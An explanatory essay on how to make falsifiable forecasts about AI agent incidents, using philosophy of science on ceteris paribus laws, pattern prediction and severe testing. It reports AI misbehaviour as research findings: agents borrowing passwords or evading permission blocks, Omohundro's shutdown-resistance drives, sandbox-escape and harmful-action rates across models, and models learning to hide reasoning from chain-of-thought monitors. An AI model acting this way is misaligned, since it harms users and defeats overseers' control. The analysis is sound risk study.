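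Which sense matters depends on the decision. Mill distinguished science, which studies causes one at a time, from practice, which has to consider all their effects together. A manager who must accept or reject both changes together needs to know that the rate will stay at 12, while one who can choose them separately needs to know that the permissions triple it.

### Why a test in one place matters in another

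The philosopher Nancy Cartwright asked why scientists use laws outside the conditions in which the laws are true. One of her examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, is Snell's law, which gives the angle at which light bends as it passes from one material into another. It is true only of materials whose properties are the same in every direction, and most materials aren't like that. Physicists still use such laws to explain what happens under other conditions. Cartwright argued that this makes sense only if they are learning, in ideal conditions, about a capacity that a factor keeps in messier situations.

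Suppose a testing institute finds that giving agents wider permissions triples their rate of unauthorised actions on an isolated, simulated office network. A hospital wants to know whether this matters for its own agents. On Cartwright's view, it does if wider permissions have the same capacity to cause unauthorised actions in the hospital, but the experiment alone can't establish that. The hospital also needs some idea of why permissions have this effect. Perhaps agents take shortcuts when a task is tedious, and an agent with access to more records can find more shortcuts that break its instructions. If the hospital's agents take shortcuts too, the result probably carries over, at least until the hospital replaces the model.

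However, permissions can also work in the opposite direction. An agent that lacks a permission it needs may borrow somebody's password or look for a way around the block. The UK AI Security Institute suspected that nearly impossible tasks had a similar effect in its July test. Wider permissions would remove that motive. With invented numbers:

| Unauthorised actions per 10,000 runs | Narrow permissions | Wide permissions |
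|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent can finish with narrow permissions | 2 | 6 |
| Tasks it can't finish with narrow permissions | 40 | 15 |

If narrow permissions make a tenth of a company's tasks impossible, widening them raises its overall rate from 5.8 to 6.9. If they make a fifth impossible, widening them lowers the rate from 9.6 to 7.8. Cartwright could reply that permissions have the capacity both to raise the rate and to lower it, and that the mix of tasks determines which effect is larger. That may be the right description, but a forecaster who doesn't know the mix can't say whether the rate will go up or down.

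### False or empty

The standard objection to ceteris paribus claims is a dilemma that the philosopher Marc Lange set out in 1993, crediting Carl Hempel. If the claim about permissions means that the incident rate rises whenever a company widens them, it is false, because a single company with a flat rate refutes it. If it means that the rate rises unless something interferes, its defender can answer any flat rate by saying that something must have interfered, which makes the claim true whatever the rate does.

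Lange's example is a woman who says she can run a four-minute mile. After each failure she adds an exception, such as "not on this track" or "not on sunny Tuesdays in March". Eventually it becomes clear that she never committed herself to anything.

A speaker can avoid the problem by listing the exceptions in advance. John Earman, John Roberts and Sheldon Smith call claims with a definite list of exceptions "lazy", presumably because the speaker left out a list they could have written. They argue that claims whose exceptions nobody could fully list have no clear meaning, can't be tested and don't count as laws. "Birds can fly", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is such a claim because any finite list of things that stop birds from flying will leave some out.

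The running claim also looks open-ended, because nobody could list everything that might keep the rate down, such as an outage, a cautious system prompt or a change in training. Lange answers that a speaker needs to mention only the factors that happen often enough, and make a large enough difference, to spoil predictions made for her purpose. An economist who says that a larger supply lowers the price needn't add "unless a comet destroys all life on Earth". Similarly, a forecaster can ignore fires in data centres, but she has to mention approval steps if they are common, because they can cancel the whole effect. People will disagree about borderline cases, but they can settle many of these disputes by finding out how common a factor is.

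### Other things equal, or other things absent?

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz pointed out that the phrase covers two kinds of claim. An exclusive claim requires disturbing factors to be absent. "Planets have elliptical orbits" is true only if no significant force other than the sun's gravity acts on the planet, and holding the other forces constant isn't enough. A comparative claim requires only that the other factors stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is that more alcohol in a driver's blood makes an accident more likely.

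The claim about wider permissions has the same form as the one about alcohol. It still holds when there is an approval step, as long as the step is in place both before and after permissions are widened. In the made-up company, wider permissions raise the incident rate from 4 to 12 with the approval step and from 12 to 36 without it.

A comparative claim is also much easier to test, because random assignment balances the other factors across the groups, apart from chance, even if nobody knows what they are. If a large trial finds no difference, the claim's defender can't just blame an unknown factor, since that factor would have been about equally common in both groups. The dilemma is therefore much weaker for comparative claims.

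Only the factors that permissions don't affect have to stay equal. Suppose agents take 20 actions per run with narrow permissions and 60 with wide ones, and each action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being unauthorised. Wide permissions then raise the rate of unauthorised actions from 2 to 6 per 10,000 runs, but the rate per action doesn't change. Someone who compared agents action by action would find no effect, because they would have held constant the number of actions, which is what the permissions change. The forecaster therefore needs to say whether she means the rate per run or per action.

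Random assignment can still mislead if the change being tested brings another change with it. A new teaching method may get better results in a trial only because its novelty motivates the teachers. Likewise, a developer who expands an agent's permissions may add a long description of the new tools to its prompt, and the extra text may make the agent follow its instructions less reliably. A third group of runs, with the description but not the permissions, would separate the two effects.

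More seriously, a trial strongly supports the claim only for the population it sampled. Schurz proved that a comparative claim is true in all circumstances only if the causes don't interact, in a technical sense. In moderately complex systems, they usually do interact. In the second made-up example, the effect of permissions depends on whether the agent can finish its task with narrow ones. A trial would support the running claim at a company where a tenth of tasks can't be finished that way, but refute it at a company where a fifth can't. The forecaster has to add a restriction, such as "for tasks the agent can finish with narrow permissions", which makes the claim partly exclusive again. But she can name and check this one exception, which is much better than having an open-ended list.

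### Explaining the failures

Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey accept open-ended exceptions to a claim but require each one to be explained. They compare "other things being equal" to a cheque, because anyone who uses the phrase promises that whenever the claim fails, some other factor will explain the failure, and that there will be evidence for this factor apart from the failure itself. If nobody can find such a factor, the speaker has not kept the promise.

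Suppose a company widened its agents' permissions in March and its incident rate stayed at 12 per 10,000 runs. Saying that the agents must have been unusually careful that month doesn't meet the requirement if the flat rate is the only evidence of their care. It would be enough to show that the company added an approval step on 3 March and that, according to its log, employees refused 24 unauthorised actions in 10,000 runs.

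This rules out the runner's excuses, but Earman and Roberts showed that it also allows absurd claims, such as "other things being equal, all spherical bodies conduct electricity". A wooden ball doesn't conduct, but its molecular structure explains why, and chemists have independent evidence of that structure. So the claim passes, even though shape has nothing to do with conductivity. By the same reasoning, someone could claim that agents whose names begin with a vowel take more unauthorised actions. Whenever such an agent behaves well, an investigator could probably find an approval step or an easy task to explain it.

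In another way, the requirement is too strict. As Schurz points out, it assumes that every event has a deterministic cause. Language models are partly random, so sometimes there is no such cause to find. If wider permissions raise a company's expected number of unauthorised actions from two a year to six, the Poisson formula still gives a 6% chance of two or fewer in the year after the change. A forecaster should be able to attribute the lack of a rise to chance, but only about as often as the formula predicts. If 40 of 100 such companies saw no rise, chance would explain only about six of them.

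### Changing the permissions

James Woodward doesn't think there are genuine ceteris paribus laws. He and Christopher Hitchcock ask instead whether a relationship still holds when someone intervenes. An intervention sets one variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. For example, if a coin toss decides an agent's permissions, those permissions no longer depend on how hard the agent's task is.

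Woodward and Hitchcock call a generalisation invariant if it holds for at least two values of the variable set by intervention. This requirement rules out the absurd claims. If a developer only renames its agents, for example, their behaviour should stay the same, just as a copper ball still conducts electricity after someone hammers it into a cube.

Invariance comes in degrees. Suppose agents can have permission to read files, to edit them, to delete them, or to do anything an administrator can. The incident rate might rise from read to edit permission and again from edit to delete, then level off. The running claim would then be true over only part of the range, and the forecaster should say which part.

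Lange objects that requiring a relationship to work for two values is too weak a test to separate laws from accidents. This also matters to forecasters, because a relationship could pass this minimal test in a single trial with one model and one set of tasks. It doesn't have to survive changes in background conditions, such as the model or the mix of tasks, which are what change between a trial and deployment. Woodward's account defines what it means for permissions to cause unauthorised actions in the trial. To say anything about other settings, a forecaster also has to report how many models, kinds of task and companies she has tried.

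### Tendencies as dispositions

Several philosophers have revived Mill's answer in a modern form. On this view, the running claim describes what wider permissions are disposed to do. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, and it stays fragile when packed in foam. Similarly, wider permissions could be disposed to raise the incident rate even at a company whose approval step keeps that rate flat, so such a company isn't an exception to the claim.

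Peter Lipton noted that this solves a puzzle about claims whose ideal conditions never quite occur, since a disposition can be real without ever fully showing itself. Hüttemann (2014), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics*, argues that physicists don't have to list disturbing factors in their laws because they have methods for handling those factors. Stephen Mumford and Rani Lill Anjum go further and treat tending as a distinct kind of connection, stronger than possibility but weaker than necessity.

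Earman and Roberts object that a tendency doesn't explain what happened if nobody knows whether it was the dominant one. Defenders reply that scientists can combine several tendencies using a law of composition. In mechanics, for example, the forces on an object add up to a total force, which determines how the object accelerates. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it's disputable whether such laws exist in general.

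No comparable law exists for AI safeguards. In the made-up company, the effects happened to multiply. Wider permissions tripled the rate and the approval step cut it to a third, which gives 12 × 3 × ⅓ = 12. But wider permissions also triple the number of unauthorised actions that employees have to catch. If employees start to approve requests out of habit and stop only a third of those actions, the rate is 36 × ⅔ = 24. A forecaster could be right that wider permissions raise the rate and that approval steps lower it, and still predict only half the actual rate.

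Lipton himself raised a further difficulty, which he called "Hume's revenge". To define a disposition, one has to say when it shows itself. A fragile glass breaks when someone drops it, unless it lands on carpet, foam or water, so the definition needs the same unfinished list of exceptions. "Wider permissions are disposed to raise the rate" is as empty as the original claim if the speaker can't say under what conditions the rate would rise. In practice, the best way to specify those conditions is to describe a comparison that would reveal the rise, which Schurz's comparative reading and Woodward's interventions already require.

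Other philosophers interpret such claims statistically rather than causally. For Schurz, exclusive claims in biology and the social sciences mean that something is normally so, which implies that it is so in most cases. He defends this with the evolutionary argument that living things and the products of cultural evolution wouldn't have survived if they didn't usually work. That argument gives some support to "agents normally follow their instructions", since developers tend to withdraw agents that don't. It doesn't support the running claim that wider permissions lead to more misbehaviour, because no selection process favours companies where this happens. Showing that misbehaviour rises in most companies would require counting them, including those where it didn't rise.

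### Omohundro's drives

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made what is probably the best-known claim of this kind about AI. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

Omohundro's usual example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) argues that the robot can't win games after someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. More computing power would help it win, so it also has a reason to break into other computers. Nothing in its goal counts against either action.

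The 2013 article defines the drives as tendencies that systems will act upon "unless something explicitly contradicts them". In the 2008 version, counteracting a drive seems to remove it. In the 2013 version, the drive could still be there, just as gravity still pulls on a rising balloon. The difference matters when a safeguard fails. Suppose an agent has never prevented its own shutdown. If this is because training changed its goals, it should still not resist when a monitor is down. If the monitor was blocking its attempts, they will start to succeed. A developer can check by switching the monitor off in an isolated test. Omohundro recommends both giving systems cooperative goals and constraining them with enforced laws.

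Omohundro's qualifier "unless explicitly counteracted" leads to the dilemma. In the AI Security Institute's July test, agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs. A supporter of Omohundro could say that the agents in those 10 runs showed a drive to acquire whatever would help them solve the challenge, and that training counteracted the drive in the other 112. A critic could say that the agents in those 112 runs had no such drive. Both descriptions fit the data. To decide between them, a developer could run the same tasks on versions of one model with and without the training that supposedly counteracts the drive.

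Critics have focused on the step from incentives to behaviour. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed Omohundro's idea into the thesis of "instrumental convergence", that certain means, such as survival and resources, would help an agent achieve almost any goal, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and might not work. An AI system that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by hoarding resources first.

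Replying that these drawbacks would be small for a superintelligent agent assumes knowledge of what the agent wants, since a drawback is something the agent doesn't want. The thesis was supposed to hold without that knowledge. Gallow also shows that the thesis becomes trivial if "power" just means the ability to achieve one's goals without drawbacks. Power is then useful to everyone by definition, but only in the sense that free birthday candles are too.

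Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational agent would choose if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources, and concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence leads to catastrophe by default. This is a strong objection to arguments that assume nothing about an agent's goals. It applies less to agents that developers have trained for particular tasks, whose goals are presumably far from random, and he sets that issue aside.

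Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* likewise separates the claim that something would help an agent from the claim that the agent is likely to pursue it. But the critics differ on goal preservation. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals, while one of the few biases Gallow finds is toward preserving desires.

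In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares side with Omohundro and try to formalize his largely philosophical argument. They point out that an outcome can be predictable even when an agent's individual moves aren't. Any tendency forecast depends on this, but it doesn't fill the gap that Gallow identifies. An argument from incentives can show that an influence exists, but a forecaster also needs to know how often it prevails over the agent's other reasons.

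### What the speaker owes

Each account asks something different of a person who asserts that wider permissions raise the rate of unauthorised actions:

| Account | What the speaker has to provide |
|---|---|
| Mill | For each company with a flat rate, the disturbing cause, and signs of its effect in other cases |
| Cartwright | A reason to think permissions work the same way in the hospital as in the test |
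| Lange | A list of the exceptions that are common and large enough to spoil the forecast |
| Schurz (comparative) | A comparison in which only permissions, and whatever they affect, differ |
| Pietroski and Rey | Evidence for each excuse other than the flat rate itself |
| Woodward | A trial that sets permissions from outside, and the range over which the rate rises |
| Hüttemann and other dispositional accounts | A method for dealing with approval steps and other safeguards, including how their effects combine |
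| Statistical readings | A count of all the companies that widened permissions, including those with no rise |

A forecaster who had done most of this work might write: "For coding agents on tasks they can finish with narrow permissions, permission to edit shared databases at least doubles the share of runs with an unauthorised action, with or without an approval step." Earman, Roberts and Smith could hardly object that this claim lacks a clear meaning, and one large randomised trial could refute it. It covers much less than the original claim, and it doesn't apply to tasks that agents can't finish with narrow permissions, where wider permissions might make the agents safer.

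## When does predicting a pattern become too vague to be wrong?

A forecaster can always make a claim less likely to be wrong by saying less. For example, hardly anything could refute the claim that permissions affect how agents behave, but nobody could use it to decide anything. The economist Friedrich Hayek and the philosopher Karl Popper both worked on how little a prediction can say and still be worth testing, Hayek to defend modest predictions and Popper to attack empty ones.

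### Why Hayek settled for patterns

Hayek developed his view in *Degrees of Explanation* (1955), *The theory of complex phenomena* (1964) and his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974). He argued that to predict a particular event, people need both a theory of which circumstances matter and the facts about those circumstances. Economists can write equations for how prices settle, but they can't fill in all the values, because prices depend on what every buyer and seller knows and no observer can collect all of that.

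An economist can therefore make only what Hayek called a pattern prediction, which describes the general features of an outcome but not the individual events. His example in the lecture is a ball game between players of similar skill. Someone who knew the state of every player's attention, heart and muscles at each moment could probably predict the result. Nobody can know all of this, but a spectator who knows the rules can still say what kinds of moves to expect.

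Insurers manage without such facts by using frequencies. Hayek thought this works only for what the mathematician Warren Weaver called "unorganized complexity", where it is enough to know how often each kind of element occurs. In "organized complexity", the outcome also depends on how the elements are connected.

Groups of AI agents can show either unorganised or organised complexity. Fifty runs that can't affect one another are close to unorganised, so a forecaster needs little more than a failure rate. The 1,200 or so OpenAI agents that exchanged messages in July 2026 were organised, and knowing how often one agent misbehaves alone is little help in predicting what 1,200 will do once they can share files. A forecaster could still predict that incidents in such tests will come in bursts, with the variance of the incident counts at least twice their mean. This pattern prediction would be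 false if the counts varied as they do for independent events.

Hayek insisted that predictions of a pattern can fail. A blog post, *Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2017), reprints a passage from his 1955 essay in which a traveller learns there is no water on a certain journey. Although the warning doesn't describe anything the traveller will find, it may be more important than most statements that do, and a single well would refute it. Hayek added that a statement is a prediction even if it rules out only one conceivable event.

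Hayek admitted in his Nobel lecture that pattern predictions are "a second best". But he thought pretending to have exact knowledge was more dangerous, because governments act on it.

His own example shows how easily a modest theory can become hard to refute. He blamed unemployment on a mismatch between where people spend money and where they work. He said a general rise in wages that wasn't followed by unemployment would refute this, provided the money supply stayed constant. Yet he said economists can't measure how far prices have moved from equilibrium, and so can't test statistically whether such deviations cause unemployment. He still presented the theory as the correct explanation, largely on the basis of everyday experience. That seems far too confident for a theory that so few observations could contradict.

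### Missing facts and missing theory

Scheall (2015), in *Lesser degrees of explanation*, distinguishes two reasons a prediction may be uninformative. With a "data problem", the forecaster knows which factors matter but not their values. With a "theory problem", she doesn't know all the factors that matter, or how they are connected.

The made-up company whose agents misbehave more on impossible tasks can illustrate both. Let x be the share of tasks that agents can't finish with narrow permissions. The rates of unauthorised actions per 10,000 runs are then

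narrow permissions: 2 + 38x

wide permissions: 6 + 9x

A forecaster who knows x, the share of tasks that are impossible, can predict both rates. If she doesn't know x, she can still predict that wider permissions will raise the rate where x is below about 14% and lower it where x is above that. She would be wrong if a company with 5% impossible tasks widened permissions and its rate fell.

Now suppose the forecaster doesn't know that impossible tasks matter. She sees incident rates rise at some companies and fall at others, and more incident logs won't help her explain why if nobody recorded which tasks were impossible. She can say little more than that permissions make some difference.

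Scheall scores predictions on a scale from 0 (the statement rules out nothing) to 1 (it rules out all but one possible event). A complete theory with no data falls in between. Removing parts of the theory lowers the score further, eventually to 0. But there is no general way to tell whether a complete theory with little data rules out more than an incomplete theory with plenty of data, partly because some missing pieces matter more than others.

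Lists of conditions for AI incidents include opacity, speed and race pressure, but nobody has measured most of these conditions, and few of the lists specify how one condition changes the effect of another. Hopkins raised a further problem when he complained that Perrow defined complexity and coupling too loosely to test, since people can't collect data on a variable they can't identify.

### A pattern someone can explain but not forecast

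Philosophers of biology have described models much like Hayek's. Hands (2018), in *Hypothetical Pattern Explanations in Economic Science*, compares Hayek's view with Rohwer and Rice's work on the Hawk-Dove game, which models animals of one species competing for a resource. The model ignores differences in strength, so it can't explain any actual fight. Rohwer and Rice think it still explains why animals often hold back instead of fighting to the death, because it shows that this pattern is compatible with natural selection acting on individuals.

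A forecast has to rule out some outcomes. Showing that race pressure could lead to careless testing explains why hurried companies might have more incidents, but it doesn't rule out a year in which they have no more than patient ones.

Hands also discusses Elliott-Graves, who is less impressed by such models. Biologists who want to stop an invasive species need to know whether it will establish itself in a particular place, and a framework broad enough to cover every invasion gives them ambiguous or misleading answers. Elliott-Graves attributes this to the differences between invasions as well as their complexity. An Airbus A380 is extremely complex, but engineers can model all A380s precisely with a single description because they are so similar.

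Copies of one AI model are alike, as the aircraft are, while the companies that deploy them differ from one another as much as lakes or islands do. A pattern found in one model's test runs should therefore be a much safer guide to more runs of the same test than a pattern found at one company is to another company. Hands concludes that whether a pattern is enough depends on what people want it for.

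### What Popper asked of a prediction

Popper measured the content of a claim by what it rules out. Every circle is an ellipse, so calling a planet's orbit circular rules out everything that calling it elliptical does, plus every ellipse that isn't a circle. The claim that the orbit is circular therefore has more content and is easier to refute, but it is also less likely to be true. Similarly, a forecaster who is 99% sure that AI incidents will rise may know less than one who is 60% sure that they will double.

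Probabilities complicate this measure, because a 70% forecast rules out neither outcome. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper proposed that scientists agree to treat sufficiently improbable results as refutations. The example forecast about internet access follows this advice by stating in advance what result would make the forecaster withdraw the claim of a doubling.

In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), Popper also distinguished scientific prediction from historical prophecy. Scientific predictions are normally conditional, such as that water in a kettle will boil if someone heats it, while prophecies have no conditions attached. Astronomers can predict the dates of eclipses unconditionally because the solar system is nearly isolated and its motions repeat. Human societies are neither isolated nor repetitive, and Popper thought Marx had no good grounds for prophesying the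 course of history.

The hackathon team's forecast of 1,902 recorded incidents in 2030 is close to a prophecy in this sense, because the team extended a trend without specifying what has to stay the same for it to continue. The problem is with the forecast's grounds, since people will be able to check the number in 2030.

Hayek and Popper agreed that a prediction must exclude something, and Hayek praised Popper's test in his Nobel lecture. They differed over how much a prediction should exclude. Popper wanted scientists to prefer bold theories that are easy to refute, while Hayek thought people who study complex systems often have to accept theories that are harder to refute. In *Popper and Hayek on Prediction in the Social Sciences*, Martínez-Solano concludes that Hayek's version of the test doesn't fit Popper's original aim.

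Moldoveanu points out, in an introduction to a reprint of Hayek's 1964 essay, that researchers can often turn a claim about a pattern into a sharp test. Chaos theory can't predict where a chaotic system will be in the long run, but it can predict the boundary at which orderly behaviour turns chaotic, which people can measure. Similarly, forecasters can make "incidents will come in bursts" testable by predicting that the variance in incident counts will be at least twice the mean. Hayek's argument covers only predictions that depend on facts forecasters can't get, so it doesn't excuse a developer with complete logs from predicting how large an effect will be.

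### Three versions of one forecast

Here is how much three common forms of forecast exclude:

| Forecast | What would make it false | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| "There will be more AI incidents" | Nothing, because it has no date | Each use of AI becoming safer or more dangerous |
| "Incidents will rise faster than use" | Incidents per use staying level or falling over an agreed period | Any cause of the rise |
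| "In agent deployments with condition C, the rate will be at least twice that without it, by this date, in this data" | Any ratio below two | A rise or fall in the total number of incidents |

A forecast of "more incidents" is easier to prove wrong if it includes a date and a source. Stanford HAI's count for 2025 is 362, so a forecast of "more in the AI Incident Database for 2026 than for 2025" would be false if the 2026 total were 362 or fewer. The forecaster also has to set a day for checking both totals, because editors keep adding old events to the database.

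The prediction that incidents will rise faster than use rules out a more interesting possibility, that incidents relative to use will stay flat or fall, but usually nobody has the figures on use to check it. California's self-driving cars are an exception. Their rate of incidents per mile has fallen slightly, which is mild evidence against the prediction for those cars.

A regulator learns the most about where incidents concentrate from the comparison with condition C, but that comparison doesn't imply the other two forecasts. If total incidents halved next year, "there will be more" would be false for that year, while the rate with condition C could still be three times the rate without it. Popper's measure ranks claims clearly only when one of them rules out everything the other does, as with the circle and the ellipse.

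### Would a false claim have failed?

A claim can rule out many outcomes and still pass a test that provides almost no evidence for it. The philosopher Deborah Mayo addresses this problem in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) with her severity requirement, which holds that passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false.

A rising count in the AI Incident Database is very weak evidence that AI systems are becoming more dangerous per use, because people would expect the count to rise whether or not that claim is true. The count also depends on how much people use AI and how much they report, so it can rise while AI gets safer. If use doubled in a year and reporting stayed the same, the count would fall, and so show that the claim is false, only if AI became more than twice as safe.

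Popper opens his essay on conjectures and refutations with a line from Trollope about a man who predicts evil consequences and then does his best to bring them about. A forecaster who predicts more entries in the database and then helps to search old newspapers for them is similarly helping to make the prediction come true.

The severity of a test also depends on which claim someone draws from the result. In the specimen forecast, the claim that internet access doubles the rate beats the baseline if at least 43 of 72 affected runs had access. If access made no difference, this would happen only about 6% of the time, so a pass is good evidence that access matters. But if access raised the rate by only half, the claim would still pass more than half the time, so a pass alone is poor evidence that the rate at least doubles. Equally strong evidence of at least a doubling would require about 55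 of the 72 affected runs to have had access.

### Rescuing a forecast afterwards

Anyone can protect a claim from an awkward result. Australian black swans refuted "all swans are white", but Scheall imagines a defender who replies that the Australian climate makes birdwatchers see colours inverted. Forecasters of AI incidents have less comical options:

- They can redefine the incident. A forecaster who predicted harms counts near misses once the harms fail to appear.
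- They can extend the date, so that "by the end of 2027" becomes "before long".
- They can cite a disturbing factor that they didn't list, such as an approval step.
- They can change the data source, on the grounds that the original one misses too much.
- They can narrow the condition, for example by deciding that agents behind a filter never had "real" internet access.
- They can credit the forecast itself, saying that the warning led companies to act.

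Any of these replies may be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper allowed scientists to revise a theory after a failed prediction as well as to reject it. The revision should lead to a new prediction that could also fail. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from its predicted path, and Urbain Le Verrier blamed an unknown planet. He calculated where it should be, and astronomers found Neptune there. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody could find it, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit without it.

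If a forecaster predicts unauthorised actions that don't happen, she can reasonably credit an approval step only if she also expects that step to reduce unauthorised actions at other companies. Without a further prediction like this, she could use "other things being equal" to excuse any failed forecast. If she says her own warning prevented the incidents, she should be able to name the companies that changed something in response and show that their incident rates fell more than those of companies that ignored her.

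Some changes are legitimate for practical reasons. If the written definition doesn't settle whether opening a forbidden page counts as an unauthorised action, reviewers who don't know which runs had internet access can decide, then apply the decision to every run. If the OECD replaces its classifier halfway through the forecast period, the forecaster has good reason to ask for a consistent series. It helps to check whether she would have raised the same problem had the forecast come true. Extending the date from 2027 to 2029 creates a new forecast, and the original still counts as a miss.

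A test is also weaker if the forecaster can choose the definition, date and data source after seeing the results. Suppose a false claim has a 6% chance of passing under any one combination of these. If the forecaster can choose among five combinations, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.94^5, or about 27%. In practice the combinations overlap, so the chance would be lower than 27%, but still above 6%. Writing down one combination beforehand keeps it at 6%.

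### Ice in hot water

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, with anything like today's methods, everyone will die. They don't claim to know when or how, but they say some end states are easier to predict than the route to them. Nobody can predict where each molecule goes when an ice cube drops into hot water, but the ice will melt. Similarly, a beginner who plays a top chess engine will lose, though nobody can list the moves in advance.

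They are right that such predictions are possible, and Hayek would have agreed. The claim is specific enough to be wrong, because it rules out any future in which people build superintelligence this way and live with it for long. It is also conditional, so it isn't a prophecy in Popper's sense.

Critics object that people can predict the end state of the ice only because they have a thoroughly tested theory of heat. The theory also shows when the ice won't melt completely. Melting 20 grams of ice at 0°C takes about 6.7 kilojoules, and 200 grams of water at 80°C gives off ten times that amount in cooling to 0°C, so the ice melts whatever path the process takes. But 100 grams of water at 50°C can melt less than a third of 200 grams of ice before reaching 0°C. Predictions that a chess engine will beat a person likewise rest on a long record of such wins. No one has a comparable theory or record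 for superintelligence. Without one, anybody could call their preferred ending easy to predict, as Marx did with the fall of capitalism.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue through the rest of the book that the separate steps have evidence behind them. Developers grow AI systems by training instead of designing them part by part, and the systems already behave in ways nobody asked for. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. They also argue that only a narrow range of goals would leave humans alive and well, so developers who don't understand what they are making should expect to miss it. They add that a full-scale test isn't available, because a failure would leave nobody to try again.

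This is a serious reply, but it supports less confidence than the ice example does. It is well established that training produces unwanted behaviour. People still dispute how narrow the safe range is and whether developers can correct their mistakes along the way, and on these points Yudkowsky and Soares have arguments rather than a tested theory. Gallow's objections to instrumental convergence are part of that dispute. Nobody could safely run the decisive test, which is an excellent reason for caution but doesn't make the forecast more likely to be true.

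The forecast's main weakness is that almost nothing seen before superintelligence arrives would count against it. An AI system that misbehaves seems to confirm it, and one that behaves well may only be hiding its goals or be too weak to act on them. Supporters could reduce this problem by committing to predictions about weaker systems. For example, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions much less often than its predecessor in Anthropic's simulations. Someone who thinks the newer model has merely learned to recognise simulations could predict that it will take such actions more often, at a rate closer to its predecessor's, when testers remove the signs of a test. If the rate stayed low, that explanation would have failed.

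## Do such forecasts hold when AI systems, rules and behaviour change?

Developers often replace an AI model soon after a forecaster has measured its failure rate. Companies also tighten their tests after an incident, users learn what agents can do, and regulators write new rules, sometimes because of the forecast itself.

### How much the rate moves between models

After its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic built simulations of similar situations and ran eight successive models through them. In one simulation, the agent had to find a hidden piece of text by hacking, but could only do so by going outside the systems it was allowed to touch. Anthropic counted the runs in which the agent took a severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious software package. In another simulation, the agent couldn't finish its task without probing or breaking out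 of its sandbox, the closed environment it runs in.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A forecast that each model would behave like the previous one would have been wrong by an average of 23 percentage points on the rate of harmful actions and 19 on the escape rate. Chance explains little of the change in harmful actions between models, because with 150 runs per model the standard error is at most about four points. The escape rate mostly fell, but the rate of harmful actions showed no steady trend.

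Anthropic warns that its rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test, because the program running the simulations tries to provoke bad behaviour. It also warns that the exact ranking of the models is uncertain. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports an even sharper change between two models. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of simulated hacking tests, while its successor Astra never did. Both companies were testing their own products, but changes this large are a good reason not to apply an old model's rate to a new one.

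### When a new rule changes behaviour

The economist Robert Lucas described a related problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). In the data of the time, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, and some economists concluded that governments could create jobs by accepting more inflation. Lucas objected that the relationship depended on what people expected. A simple version is

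unemployment = 5% − 0.5 × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

If people expect 2% inflation and get 4%, firms mistake the higher prices for extra demand and hire more workers, so unemployment falls from 5% to 4%. But if the government aims for 4% inflation every year, people come to expect it, and unemployment returns to 5%. The old data showed a real relationship between inflation and unemployment, but it disappeared once the government tried to use it to lower unemployment.

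A safety rule can fail in the same way. If a regulator makes approval steps compulsory because they have worked so far, companies may feel safe enough to give their agents wider permissions. In the made-up company discussed earlier, wider permissions cancelled the whole benefit of the approval step. The regulator's estimate of that benefit was correct only as long as companies didn't widen permissions.

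Models can also adapt through training. Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If a monitor catches 90% of bad actions and the developer then penalises everything it flags during training, the model may learn to behave better or to write reasoning that the monitor doesn't flag, and in either case the 90% figure no longer applies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a fraction of the company's training runs accidentally used the chain of thought. The company tries hard to avoid this because it could teach models to hide their actual reasoning.

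Lucas showed that statistical relationships can break down when policy changes, but not that they always do. The economists Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed the empirical literature in 1995 and found little evidence that his critique mattered in practice. A forecaster can at least check whether a number depends on people's behaviour, since a new rule could easily affect how carefully employees read approval requests but won't affect how often a disk fails.

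Lucas wanted economists to build their models on things that policy doesn't change, such as people's preferences. This is harder with AI, because developers retrain AI systems to change how the systems behave.

### When a warning prevents what it predicts

A forecast is self-defeating if it prompts people to prevent what it predicts. Suppose 8% of a group of test runs will go wrong if nobody reacts, but companies tighten their tests in proportion to the published forecast, so that a forecast of x% leads to an actual rate of (8 − 0.6x)%. A forecaster who publishes 8% will look badly wrong, because the rate will be 3.2%. If she publishes 5%, her forecast will be accurate, because the rate will fall to 5%.

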